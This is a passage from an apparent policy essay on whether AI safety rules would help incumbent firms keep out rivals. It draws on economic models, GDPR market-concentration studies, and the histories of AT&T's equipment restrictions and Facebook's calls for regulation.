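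The rule must also cover entrants. An exemption that ends when a firm grows only partly shields them, because a founder who looks ahead will count the later cost. If the entrant in the example had to pay for only half of the period, it would pay 7.5 instead of 15 and would still enter, with a profit of 2.5. A longer obligation or a higher cost could keep it out. The effect of an exemption depends on how soon a firm outgrows it and how much the firm is earning by then.

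Finally, the rule helps the incumbent only if it keeps out a company that would otherwise have entered. If getting started cost 50 instead of 30, the entrant would stay away without any regulation, and the incumbent would earn 100. A rule costing 15 would then reduce the incumbent's profit to 85 without any benefit. A frontier developer whose competitors already can't afford the computing power is in much the same position, as the economist interviewed by Wei and colleagues suggested. It would have a commercial reason to oppose a safety law. If getting started cost only 5, the rule's cost, F, would have to exceed 35 to keep the entrant out. A rule is therefore most likely to keep out entrants that could only just compete without it.

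The example also assumes a single incumbent, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already compete with one another. Suppose three leaders earn 20 each, and a fourth firm would reduce that to 12. Keeping it out is worth 8 to each leader, so a rule that costs each of them 15 would leave them worse off. Hviid and Olczak's proof relies on the same pattern, in which each additional competitor takes less from the others than the one before. Each leader would also benefit from another's lobbying, so each has a reason to leave the lobbying to the others. An established company may therefore gain much less from a costly rule than accusations of monopoly suggest, unless the rule would also remove one of its current competitors.

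### Are AI safety rules especially easy to capture?

Metcalf argued in the journal *AI & Society* in 2025 that AI safety regulation is particularly vulnerable to capture. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of the article, powerful incumbents could exploit safety rules for economic or political advantage, and captured rules could themselves cause harms and injustices.

The worry deserves to be taken seriously because the companies that build frontier models hold much of the knowledge about them. Dickinson cites research finding that agencies lack the expertise and resources to regulate new technologies on their own, so they turn to industry specialists. A regulator that must ask developers which tests are necessary will struggle to tell an essential test from one that mainly burdens competitors.

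An aviation regulator can count crashes before and after a new rule, but there is nothing to count when a rule is meant to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened. An excessive requirement could therefore stay in force for years without anyone being able to show that it was excessive. Public fear also provides the kind of concern that Yandle thought made these alliances successful.

But the same conditions help companies that want weaker rules. A developer can use its superior knowledge to persuade officials that a test is unnecessary, and nobody can point to a past catastrophe that the test would have prevented. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed also worried mainly about weak rules. In 15 of the 17 interviews, they named agenda-setting, or influence over which issues policymakers take up, as a channel for industry influence, and in nine they named the management of information.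 Metcalf's argument is therefore a reason to be suspicious of companies' influence over safety rules, but not a reason to expect the rules to be too strict.

### Two formal models of AI safety rules

Economic theory also suggests that a company can gain from a costly rule without excluding anyone. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that makes a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either or both. The companies agree how to divide the revenue. The model maker then decides how much to invest in safety, and the specialist decides how much to add.

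In their simplest example, the finished product reaches a safety level of 0.5 without regulation. If the regulator imposes a floor of 0.49 on the specialist alone, safety falls to 0.49. The model maker knows that the specialist must reach the floor, so it cuts its own investment and leaves the specialist to make up the difference. If the two companies split the revenue equally, the model maker's payoff rises from about 0.19 to about 0.25, while the specialist's falls from 0.19 to almost nothing.

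Mensch proposed regulating applications instead of models, expecting application makers to press developers for better models. In this model, a weak rule has the opposite effect, and a model maker such as Mistral could profit from it. The result holds only for safety minimums slightly below the level the companies would have reached anyway.

Floors on both companies can work much better. With a floor of 0.5 for the model maker and 1 for the finished product, safety doubles and each company's payoff rises to 0.25. Both would have liked this arrangement without a law, but the specialist would have saved money at the last step by adding less safety than it had promised, and the model maker, expecting this, would not have relied on the promise. The law makes the promise credible. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies openly call for regulation. If so, a company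 could have a commercial motive for requesting safety rules other than keeping out competitors.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reached a different conclusion about weak rules. In Tsoy's model, one provider sells access to an AI model to several competing firms, and a minimum safety level never reduces total investment in safety, whether it applies to the provider or to its customers. Tsoy attributes the disagreement to Laufer and colleagues' simpler assumptions about costs, competition and bargaining. It is still unclear whether a weak rule on applications would backfire in practice.

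Tsoy also found that overly strict audits could make the provider leave the market, because its profits would no longer cover the required safety investment. In the model, the provider's income grows with the size of the market, but the cost of reaching a given safety level stays the same, like the fixed cost in the worked example. This suggests that a provider with few customers would leave before one with many. But Tsoy's main analysis has only one provider, so it cannot show whether a larger competitor would take over the business. It also assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks, the subject of the disputed warnings.

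Both of these models centre on a single AI model maker, with no rival for a rule to shut out, and neither uses data on companies that entered or left a market. Tsoy cites theoretical work by Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt that does study entry, assuming that a new provider must be sufficiently safe compared with existing ones. To find out how often real rules have kept competitors out, researchers have to compare markets before and after a law takes effect, as they have done with European privacy law.

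## Did data-protection law strengthen the largest technology firms?

The European Union adopted its main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in April 2016 and began enforcing it on 25 May 2018. The GDPR is probably the best-measured case of a costly rule for technology companies, because researchers could compare websites, app stores and investors before and after a single date.

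The law covers information about identifiable people, including the identifiers in cookies, the small files websites use to recognise visitors. A company needs a legal basis, such as consent, to use this information. It must state its purpose in advance, collect no more than it needs, keep records that prove it complies, and report breaches. People can ask to see, correct or delete their data, or to take it to another service. The law also applies to companies outside Europe if they serve people there.

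Few of these duties were wholly new, as Martin and von Grafenstein note in *Innovation and the GDPR* (2026), a review of the research. But the GDPR raised the maximum fine to €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever was higher. Earlier maximums had ranged from €12,000 to €600,000 depending on the country, according to Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022).

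### Google's larger share of a smaller market

Most websites rely on outside vendors for advertising, video, visitor statistics and similar services. The vendor's code runs in the visitor's browser and often collects personal data, so under the GDPR every vendor became a legal risk for the site. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded which vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used during 2018, browsing each site as if from France. One week after enforcement began, the average number of vendors per site had dropped from 14.5 to 12.4. About three quarters of that drop came within a few days of the enforcement date.

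They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of firms' market shares. Four firms with 25 per cent each score 2,500. If one grew to 70 per cent and the others shrank to 10 per cent each, the score would be 5,200, and a monopoly scores 10,000. Across all web vendors, the index rose from 146 to 171, or 17 per cent, in a week. The level is low because sites use many vendors at once and because the calculation counts Google's services separately.

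| Type of service | Vendors per site after 1 week | Concentration after 1 week | Concentration after 27 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | −14.4% | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | −24.1% | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | −9.7% | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | −10.9% | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | −11.5% | +3.8% | −3.6% |

Google and Facebook account for the whole increase. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competing one, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9 per cent of the time. Concentration among the other vendors fell by 6.2 per cent.

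Yet both companies lost customers. Facebook's code was on 49.8 per cent of the sites before the deadline and 45.0 per cent a week later. Google's share of all links between sites and vendors still rose from 28.8 to 31.9 per cent, because its competitors lost more. The larger share did not necessarily increase Google's revenue, although Johnson and colleagues cite a *Wall Street Journal* analysis suggesting that both companies' revenue grew faster than Europe's digital advertising market that year.

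By the end of 2018 the number of vendors and the overall index had returned to their old levels. Of the four main types of service, only advertising, which regulators had examined most closely, remained more concentrated than before. Johnson and colleagues trusted the one-week figures more, since much else can change in seven months. Vendor use had been growing by about 6 per cent a year before the law, so a return to the old level may still mean some lasting loss.

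Peukert and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites from May 2017 to November 2018 and found a far smaller change. Their index, which treats Google as one firm, rose by 1.7 per cent, and Google's share rose by 0.3 percentage points from 29.7 per cent. Google gained 1.4 points in visitor analytics and lost 1.1 in video and audio players. Much of the gap between the two studies is probably due to where the data were collected. Peukert and colleagues collected their main data using computers in California, so they would have missed changes that sites made only for European visitors.

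They also found that websites with no legal duty to obey the GDPR cut their use of vendors. This makes the law's effect harder to measure, because the comparison group also reacted to the law. Still, both teams found that Google gained share. Excluding Google, Peukert and colleagues found no significant change in concentration, while Johnson and colleagues still found a rise of 3.4 per cent, which disappeared only when they also excluded Facebook.

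### Missing apps

The most dramatic figures come from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between July 2016 and October 2019. The number of apps available fell by almost a million, about 32 per cent, between the end of 2017 and the end of 2018. The rate at which new apps appeared fell by 47.2 per cent.

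The number of new apps that went on to reach 10,000 installations fell nearly as much as the number of new apps overall, so the law presumably discouraged some apps that people would have used, not just unwanted ones. Janßen and colleagues used a model of demand to estimate that the drop in new apps would eventually reduce the benefit users get from apps by about a third.

The app exits are doubtful evidence of the GDPR's effects, however. According to a University of Oxford response (2022), Google began its first large removal of outdated apps at about the same time. On one day in late March, nearly two months before the GDPR applied, Google's store lost 116,654 apps. Apple's store had no comparable drop. Europe also provided less than 18 per cent of the revenue from Google's store, so it would be odd for a European law to have caused a third of the store's apps to disappear.

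Google's clear-out less easily explains the shortage of new apps, because Janßen and colleagues found that entry also halved on Apple's store. Entry had started to fall on both stores before May 2018. They attribute this early decline to developers anticipating the law, but a market cooling for other reasons would show the same pattern. Because the law's reach was worldwide, they again lacked a good comparison group.

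Their survey of 650 German app developers, from October 2019, is more modest and in some ways more convincing. Administrative burdens were a problem for 85 per cent and additional costs for 48 per cent. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey covered only developers who had survived, so the true losses may be greater. But neither the survey nor the store data shows whether large app makers gained from the apps that small ones gave up.

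### Less money from America

Young companies need investors, so a fall in investment could mean fewer competitors years later. Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture deals in Europe and elsewhere from January 2014 to April 2019. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary by the study's publisher, reports a 26.1 per cent fall in monthly deals for EU ventures relative to American ones, and a 30.3 per cent fall for ventures up to three years old. The reduction was larger in the first six months after the GDPR took effect, but part of it lasted through the following six.

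These are relative figures. Martin and von Grafenstein point out that venture investment in the EU kept growing until 2021, but more slowly than in the United States. The difference might therefore partly reflect an American boom, although the sharper decline for data-dependent ventures suggests that the GDPR also played a part.

*Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes a later analysis of 97,717 deals between 2014 and 2019. Deals in the EU led by American investors fell by 21 per cent relative to deals in the United States, while there was no statistically significant decline among European investors. The American decline eased with time, and Americans increasingly joined deals alongside European partners. A revised version of the study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*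 (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), compared industries that rely heavily on data with others on both sides of the Atlantic. Rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2 per cent in the data-reliant European industries.

If compliance costs had made European start-ups much less profitable, European investors should have pulled back too, but they did not. This suggests that part of the problem was the difficulty of judging an unfamiliar legal risk from another continent. Start-ups that cannot raise money for this reason are harmed just as much, but clearer guidance could reduce the uncertainty without weakening the law.

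### Effects that faded or never appeared

Martin and von Grafenstein report that web tracking mostly recovered within 6 to 18 months, though not always fully. On European news and media sites, the average number of cookies from outside companies fell from about 87 to 32 around the GDPR deadline, then rose to 58. Tracking in apps changed even less. In *Before and after GDPR* (2021), Kollnig and colleagues found that the law had no large effect on how trackers were distributed across Android apps in Britain, where Google and Facebook remained dominant.

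News publishers depend largely on advertising, so they had reason to fear the law. *Does Privacy Regulation Harm Content Providers?* (Lefrere and colleagues, 2026) compared European with American news sites over several years. European sites lost some page views per user, but the study found no reduction in the amount of new content or in measures of its quality, and no difference in how many sites survived. *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation* (Johnson, 2024) also reports that the law had no apparent effect on the connections between the networks that make up the internet.

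Yang and Liu (2025), in *Data rule hanging over platform competition*, concluded that the GDPR reduced concentration among social media companies in the EU up to 2020 and had very little influence afterwards. Social media companies deal directly with the public, so the law applied to the dominant firms' own use of data, whereas in the vendor market websites decided which suppliers to keep.

Evidence of lasting harm comes mainly from company accounts and surveys. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Frey and Presidente (2024) found that the law lowered technology firms' profits by about 2.1 per cent but not their sales, and that smaller firms bore more of the burden. An earlier version of the study, *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), found no statistically significant effect on the profits or sales of large companies such as Facebook, Microsoft,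 Amazon and Google. These findings fit the entrenchment claim better than any of the website data does, though they show the largest firms avoiding a loss rather than gaining from the law.

In surveys by BitKom, the German digital industry's association, 14 per cent of companies blamed the GDPR for failed or abandoned innovation projects in 2019, and at least 56 per cent have done so every year since. BitKom has an interest in lighter rules, and managers may find it convenient to blame a law for a failed project. The research institute ZEW found milder effects. Up to 2020, German firms' total output of innovations had not fallen, but their sales from entirely new kinds of product had dropped by 0.9 per cent. Smaller, younger and service firms accounted for most of that drop.

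Another widely cited result is weaker than it looks. Demirer and colleagues (2024) found that by 2020 European customers of a large cloud provider were storing 26 per cent less data than American ones, relative to earlier trends. Martin and von Grafenstein object that the gap was widest among manufacturers, which handle relatively little personal data, and that investment in AI was growing rapidly in the United States at the time. They reject several of the best-known studies, yet conclude that the GDPR has on balance significantly hindered innovation in Europe. That may well be right, but a law can hinder innovation without helping the largest firms.

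### Why the large firms gained share

The GDPR could favour large firms in several ways, and the entrenchment claim depends on only one, fixed compliance costs such as legal advice and record-keeping. The profit figures and the survey of app developers both support this mechanism, but neither measures its effect on market share.

Consent requirements could have had the same effect even if all firms had faced the same costs. People tend to agree more readily when they know the company and get something in return. Martin and von Grafenstein describe a well-known company that asked its customers for permission again after the GDPR. The share agreeing to at least some data collection rose from 57 to 72 per cent, but only 3.5 per cent agreed to let the company pass their data to others. Such refusals would most hurt an entrant that has no customers of its own and has to get data from others.

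Johnson and colleagues tested whether consent explained why concentration among web vendors rose. If it did, concentration should have risen mostly on sites that had installed tools for asking permission, but it rose by 25 points both on those sites and on the others. A possible reason is that none of the 1,000 popular European sites surveyed in August 2018 named its vendors on the first consent screen, so visitors had no chance to favour a familiar name.

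The remaining explanation is the websites' own choices. A site could share legal responsibility for what its vendors did with visitors' data, so it had good reason to use fewer vendors, and it usually kept the largest. It may have trusted Google's lawyers more than those of a small advertising company. In that case fixed costs still matter indirectly, because a large vendor can spread the expense of looking trustworthy over more customers. But the site may also have kept Google because it brought in more money. Sites kept Google and Facebook in 2018 even though neither had joined the industry's common system for passing on consent, which made keeping them extra work.

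The 17 per cent rise in concentration, probably the most quoted figure in this debate, is therefore poor evidence that compliance costs seriously harm small firms. Concentration rose when the law gave business customers a reason to use fewer suppliers.

### Regulation and start-ups across the American economy

Broader studies of American regulation disagree on how much it holds back new firms. Nathan Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok examined in 2018 whether regulation could explain the long decline in the American start-up rate. They used a database that counts binding words such as "shall" and "must" in federal rules and estimates which industries each rule affects. They concluded that federal regulation was not the cause, because start-up rates had fallen in lightly regulated industries as well as heavily regulated ones, and more regulation was not associated with fewer new firms.

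Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon reached a different conclusion in *The Failure of Free Entry* (2019). New firms would normally be expected to enter industries where existing firms have valuable prospects. The two researchers measured those prospects by comparing firms' stock-market value with the cost of their assets, and found that American entrants followed this pattern until the late 1990s, after which the link disappeared. They attributed much of the change to regulation and lobbying, finding that new rules hurt small firms relative to large ones, especially in industries that lobbied heavily.

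Both findings can be true. Regulation may not explain why start-ups became rarer across the whole economy, but it may still protect incumbents in the industries that lobby hardest to shape it. Counting restrictive words also gives an important prohibition the same weight as a trivial form, so an average over thousands of rules cannot show what any particular rule does. The second study is more worrying for AI because it connects harm to small firms with both lobbying and the volume of rules.

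In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (2023), Francesco Trebbi, Miao Ben Zhang and Michael Simkovic used records of what employees did at American workplaces from 2002 to 2014 to estimate the share of each firm's wage bill spent on obeying government rules. The average was 1.34 per cent. The share rose with firm size up to around 500 employees and then declined, whereas purely fixed costs would have made it fall steadily as firms grew.

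Very small firms are often exempt from the rules, and they may ignore those that nobody enforces against them. The relative burden seems heaviest for companies that are too large for this leniency but lack the scale of the leaders, and these are also the companies most likely to become serious competitors. The study covers only labour costs at existing firms, so it excludes people who decided not to start a company because of the rules.

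### Did the largest firms want the GDPR?

The largest technology firms mostly fought the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. After the European Commission proposed the law in 2012, members of the European Parliament tabled nearly 4,000 amendments. In 2013 the website LobbyPlag showed that some of these contained passages copied word for word from lobbying papers by companies including Amazon and eBay. In 2019 the *Observer* reported on internal Facebook documents that described the company's efforts to influence the law, including through the Irish government.

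The law has since cost them money. The French data regulator fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million over cookies in December 2020, and Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million in January 2022. Amazon is still asking for changes, and its *GDPR's economic footprint* promotes a study by the economist Francesco Decarolis that recommends reforms to the law, including simpler certification for small companies. A firm that valued the GDPR mainly as a barrier against small competitors would have little reason to support that change.

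Google gained market share under a law that legislators wrote to protect privacy and that the technology industry had tried to weaken. Inferring the law's purpose from that gain would therefore give the wrong answer, and the same kind of inference is no more reliable for AI developers.

A company that opposed a law may still come to support it after it passes. Once the company has paid for its compliance system, it may prefer that newcomers bear the same cost, as Viscusi suspected of the large textile firms. Facebook later called for similar privacy rules in other countries. But accepting or even supporting a law after it passes is different from warning of a danger in order to get that law passed.

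### What carries over to AI

The GDPR covers a ten-person start-up almost as fully as it covers Google. An AI safety law with a threshold would exempt most firms of that size, so the costs that German app developers reported are a poor guide to how it would affect small firms. The findings of Trebbi and colleagues are a reason to look instead at firms just above the threshold, which would have to meet all the law's requirements with less revenue than the leaders.

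The GDPR also restricted how start-ups in advertising and analytics could use personal data, which many products depend on. A duty to test a model or publish a safety plan takes money and time but does not restrict the data a company can use. Rules on training data would be a closer parallel. Martin and von Grafenstein cite a study of companies offering voice-controlled AI after California passed its own privacy law. Companies with large stores of their own data invested more and did better financially than those without. Privacy law can thus favour established AI companies even without warnings of catastrophe.

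How long any effect would last depends partly on enforcement. Regulators did not fine anyone in the web-vendor industry until the end of 2020, long after websites had gone back to using as many vendors as before. The rebound is therefore weak evidence of what would happen under a law that regulators enforced quickly. Concentration lasted longer in advertising, where officials were paying most attention, which suggests that a strictly enforced rule could have more durable effects on the market.

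The websites' behaviour may be the most useful precedent for AI. If a hospital is legally responsible for the errors of an AI system it buys, it will probably look for a supplier with a long record, a large legal department and enough money to cover a claim. A small developer could lose the contract even if its model is just as safe and no rule applies to it directly. Mensch's proposal to regulate applications instead of models would put many customers in the hospital's position, so it might send business to the companies he wants to challenge.

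Certification could help, because a small supplier with an official certificate would not need a famous name. The GDPR provided for certificates and codes of conduct, and required the authorities to consider smaller firms' needs when setting them up. According to Martin and von Grafenstein, the authorities made the procedures so complicated that companies have hardly used them.

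## Have technology companies used safety claims or calls for regulation against rivals before?

Certification worked much better in the American telephone industry, where in the 1970s it settled a long dispute about safety. The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) had for decades kept other firms' equipment off its lines, saying the equipment might harm the network. The lawsuits that followed revealed internal documents about why AT&T wanted the restrictions.

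### AT&T's ban on other firms' devices

Before 1956 regulators accepted AT&T's monopoly of long-distance service, and of local service in areas with more than 80 per cent of the country's telephones. AT&T also had a monopoly of the telephones and office switchboards connected to its lines. It kept this equipment monopoly after Alexander Graham Bell's patents expired by cutting off customers who attached anything else, according to *Litton Systems Inc v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company* (1983), a ruling by the federal appeals court in New York. The ban on other equipment was part of AT&T's tariff, the document in which a telephone company files its prices and conditions with the regulator. State regulators approved the ban, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) later did too. A faulty device could in principle disturb other people's calls, because telephone equipment sends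 electrical signals into the network.

The Hush-A-Phone, a cup that snapped onto the mouthpiece so that people nearby could not overhear, could hardly do that. Its maker had sold more than 125,000 since 1921. AT&T told sellers and users that the tariff forbade the device, and some distributors stopped selling it. The maker complained to the FCC in December 1948. The FCC held hearings in January 1950 but did not issue its final ruling, in AT&T's favor, until December 1955.

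AT&T claimed that the clumsy Hush-A-Phone would leave more telephones off the hook, but the FCC dismissed this as "largely conjectural". The remaining harm was that the device muffled the caller's voice. According to the website History of Computer Communications, AT&T argued at the hearings that anyone in the country might get a call from a Hush-A-Phone user and have trouble hearing it. The FCC accepted this as an injury to the telephone system.

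The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the decision in November 1956 (*Hush-a-phone Corporation v. United States of America*), after Hush-A-Phone had waited almost eight years for permission. The judges pointed out that the muffling affected only the two people on the call, and that AT&T let customers produce the same effect by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece. They held that customers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". They also remarked that AT&T could sell its own devices until the FCC stopped it, while a competitor had to wait for permission.

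The FCC told AT&T in 1957 to allow any device that did no harm. AT&T rewrote its tariff but said the new version still prohibited the Carterfone, which the Texan inventor Thomas Carter began selling in 1959. When an operator placed an ordinary telephone handset in the Carterfone's cradle, someone using a two-way radio in a truck or on an oilfield could talk to a person on the telephone. Carter's company had sold about 3,500 by the end of 1966. Carter sued AT&T under the antitrust laws, and the court referred the tariff question to the FCC.

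AT&T told the FCC that it could not be responsible for the network unless it controlled every part of it, and that outside manufacturers would resist any improvement that made their products obsolete. The FCC's *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968) rejected both arguments. The commissioners found that the Carterfone did not harm the telephone system, and they struck down the tariff because it barred harmless devices along with harmful ones. The hearing examiner had excused the past ban, largely because the telephone companies had not known that the Carterfone was harmless. The commissioners considered this irrelevant, since the companies had barred the device without regard to its effect. The decision left AT&T free to exclude devices that caused damage and to set reasonable technical standards.

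### The protective devices

From January 1969, AT&T allowed customers to connect their own equipment only through a "protective connecting arrangement", a box meant to screen out harmful signals. AT&T supplied, installed and maintained the box, and charged the customer for it. It could instead have published standards for the equipment. The FCC let the new tariff take effect without approving it (*American Telephone and Telegraph Co. "Foreign Attachment" Tariff Revisions*, 1968). Commissioner Nicholas Johnson dissented, likening AT&T to an electricity company that insisted on a monopoly on toasters.

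The box raised rivals' costs in the way Salop and Scheffman later described, because customers who rented their equipment from AT&T did not need one. Litton, which sold office telephone systems, argued in court that the box alone cost more than renting a telephone from AT&T, so nobody could compete for household customers. It said the charge for the box also shut competitors out of office systems with five lines or fewer, which made up more than 90 per cent of sales of one main type of office system. Litton also described two Atlanta hotels with the same brand of switchboard. The hotel that bought its switchboard from the manufacturer needed a box, but the one that leased it through AT&T did not.

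The rule addressed a real hazard. The FCC asked the National Academy of Sciences to study it, and the Academy's *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (1970) concluded that uncontrolled connection would be harmful. Badly designed equipment could put dangerous voltages on the line, send signals that were too strong, or confuse the switching machinery. But the panel found that the network could be protected either by AT&T's box or by a technical standard with properly enforced certification of equipment, installation and maintenance. The panel included executives from AT&T and its research arm, Bell Laboratories, so its finding that the box had an adequate substitute is hard to dismiss as hostile to the company.

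Nobody produced good evidence that the hazard had caused damage. Small independent telephone companies, military bases and television networks had long connected their own equipment, apparently without trouble. In April 1973 state regulators published a study of 1,523 problem cases and concluded that customers' equipment had worsened service. Five weeks later the FCC reported that the data showed no "statistically meaningful differences" between customers' equipment and the telephone companies' own, according to History of Computer Communications' *CPE Certification and Computer Inquiry II*. According to an internal AT&T report from about 1971, carriers found it "virtually impossible to cite cases of harm".

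Only one of the two remedies hurt AT&T's rivals, so the company's choice between them was the best kind of evidence of its purpose. In September 1973 its chairman, John deButts, publicly opposed certification, saying the network was too valuable to risk by dividing responsibility for it.

Internal AT&T documents suggest another reason. In early 1968, managers asked a task force for the strongest possible case against letting customers own their equipment. The task force called a compulsory box "a redundant, artificial and economic barrier" to customers who wanted to own theirs. In 1972, an AT&T executive described the box as the last hardware barrier between the company and "unbridled, unlimited, no-holds-barred competition". A jury found that AT&T had opposed certification in bad faith and awarded Litton about $92 million, which antitrust law tripled to about $277 million. The Second Circuit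 upheld the verdict in 1983.

The verdict does not fully settle what AT&T's motives were, because the appeals court had to read the evidence in the light most favourable to Litton. AT&T argued that it had feared antitrust trouble if it judged its competitors' products itself, that several state regulators also preferred the box, and that Litton had failed because of weak products and a bribery scandal. Another competitor, Northeastern Telephone, mostly lost its suit on appeal in 1981, although the court ordered a new trial over the design of the box, according to the ruling published by Leagle. In the government's antitrust case, *United States v. American Tel. & Tel. Co* (1981), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that inferior equipment might harm the network, but that the evidence so far did not show a danger substantial enough to justify the boxes. The court issued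 that opinion before AT&T had presented its defence, and the parties settled before a final judgment.

The economic historian Peter Temin gives a more charitable account in *Did regulation keep pace with technology?* He describes engineers who were wary of outsiders and "clothed their fear of the unknown in specific scenarios for disaster". H.I. Romnes, AT&T's chairman in 1968, presented the box as a way of letting competitors in, and told executives, "The more the merrier." Temin thinks AT&T's mistake was to charge for it. The engineers' caution and the executives' commercial fears could both have been genuine. But caution explains AT&T's choice in 1968 better than its choice in 1973, by which time the company had spent years looking for damage and an outside panel had described an alternative.

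Temin also describes an AT&T warning that turned out to be right. When MCI, a small company, applied to run a private long-distance line, AT&T objected that such firms would take the busy routes that were cheap to serve and undermine the prices that supported the rest of the network. The FCC played down the danger. In Temin's view, people saw AT&T's arguments as "self-serving (which they were) and therefore incorrect (which they were not)".

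### A standard open to any manufacturer

In late 1975 the FCC adopted a registration programme, known as Part 68, with 112 pages of procedures and technical specifications. Manufacturers could register a model by showing that it met these requirements, and customers could then plug in any unit of that model without AT&T's box. The rules also covered the telephone companies' own products, though most of their existing equipment was exempt. Customers could still use unregistered equipment with a box.

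Telephone companies and state regulators challenged the programme in court. They said that registration would cost too much, and that household bills would rise without the profits on business equipment that kept those bills low. The FCC had already simplified the requirements at the companies' suggestion, a change that saved $250 million by the companies' own figures. The Fourth Circuit upheld the programme in *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977), and the majority accused the challengers of trying to preserve "private lawmaking authority over independent manufacturers". One judge dissented, partly out of concern for household customers. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 1977, almost ten years after the Carterfone decision.

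Some competitors had entered before then, although the boxes raised costs. History of Computer Communications' *AT&T and Computer Inquiry I 1969* describes how dozens of start-ups began selling modems, which let computers communicate by telephone, when the box replaced the outright ban in 1969. Litton said that within 18 months it had won almost a quarter of the sales made by AT&T's competitors, but it left the market in 1974.

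AT&T lost much more market share after registration, though not at once. It still dominated the office switchboard market in 1980, when annual sales were $2.65 billion, according to History of Computer Communications' *Networking*. The trade publication No Jitter reports that the share held by AT&T and its successors fell from about 90 per cent to about 22 per cent over four decades. It attributes the steep decline between 1970 and 1990 to the opening of the market that began with Carterfone. Customers also stopped renting, and AT&T's rental revenue fell by 19.8 per cent in 1985, from $7.2 billion the year before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Jolted by Heavy Cost of Boosting Share in High-Tech Markets*.

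Registration was not the only cause. AT&T was slow to bring out modern switchboards, and in 1984 the antitrust settlement separated it from the local telephone companies that had bought most of their equipment from its factories. Graves, Fletcher and colleagues (1984), in *Changes in the U.S. Telecommunications Industry*, expected that separation to help both American and foreign manufacturers. But a mandatory safety standard, with testing and paperwork for every manufacturer, clearly did not keep competitors out. The standard burdened small firms more than having no rule would have, but less than AT&T's box had, so the effect of a safety rule on competition depends partly on what it replaces.

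It also matters who sets and applies the standard. The FCC's *2000 biennial regulatory review of adopting technical criteria and approving terminal equipment* (2001) let the industry write standards and approve equipment, but kept the FCC's power to enforce the rules and settle disputes. By then no single company controlled the market. Established companies can still use an industry body against a newcomer, as the makers of steel electrical conduit did when they packed a standards meeting to keep out plastic conduit.

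### Facebook's calls for internet regulation

AT&T defended restrictions it had written itself. Facebook's campaign between 2019 and 2021 looks more like what critics accuse the AI companies of, because Facebook was a market leader and publicly asked the government to regulate it.

In March 2019 a gunman livestreamed part of his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, on Facebook. Two weeks later Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an article in the *Washington Post* calling for new rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and data portability. He wanted more countries to adopt privacy rules like the GDPR, under which Google had gained market share. Data portability, the right to move one's data to another service, would if anything help competitors. Facebook published more detailed proposals on content in 2020 and later ran advertisements asking Congress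 to update the internet laws of 1996.

One of those laws is Section 230, which generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. In March 2021 Zuckerberg proposed to a committee of the House of Representatives that platforms should get part of this protection only if they showed that they had adequate systems for finding and removing unlawful content. They would not be liable each time those systems missed a post. A third party could define what counted as adequate.

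The proposal suited Facebook, which by its own count already had about 35,000 people working on safety and security, and software that scanned posts automatically. A new platform would have had to build or buy such a system before it had the revenue to pay for it, so much of the cost would have been fixed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the plan would hold every platform to practices that only companies like Facebook could afford. Evan Greer of the campaign group Fight for the Future said it would solidify Facebook's monopoly power. Senator Ron Wyden, who had co-written Section 230, warned that weakening the law would entrench Facebook.

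These critics were probably right about a uniform rule, but Zuckerberg had not quite asked for one. In his written testimony, he said that the definition of an adequate system could vary with a platform's size. At the hearing, he said that small platforms should keep their immunity because removing it could hurt competition. As the worked example of fixed costs showed, a company that wants a costly rule to keep out entrants should oppose such an exemption. But the exemption would not have removed every advantage. Medium-sized competitors might have had to meet the full standard with far less money, and Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said at the same hearing that it would be hard to draw a line between large and small platforms.

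The rule never took effect, so nobody can say how it would have affected competition. The Congress that heard Zuckerberg ended in January 2023 without amending Section 230. The European Union passed a broad law on online content, the Digital Services Act, in 2022. That law puts the heaviest duties on services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, and exempts small firms from many of the other duties.

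An earlier change to Section 230 gives some idea of what might have happened. In 2018 Congress removed part of the protection for content connected with sex trafficking, after Facebook and other large technology companies, under heavy political pressure, dropped their opposition and backed a revised bill. Within days of the vote the classified advertising site Craigslist closed its personal advertisements, saying it could not take the legal risk. Facebook announced a dating service a few weeks later. The timing looks suspicious, but a firm trying to remove a competitor would not normally begin by opposing the bill and then back it under pressure.

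### Tobacco, toys and the three questions

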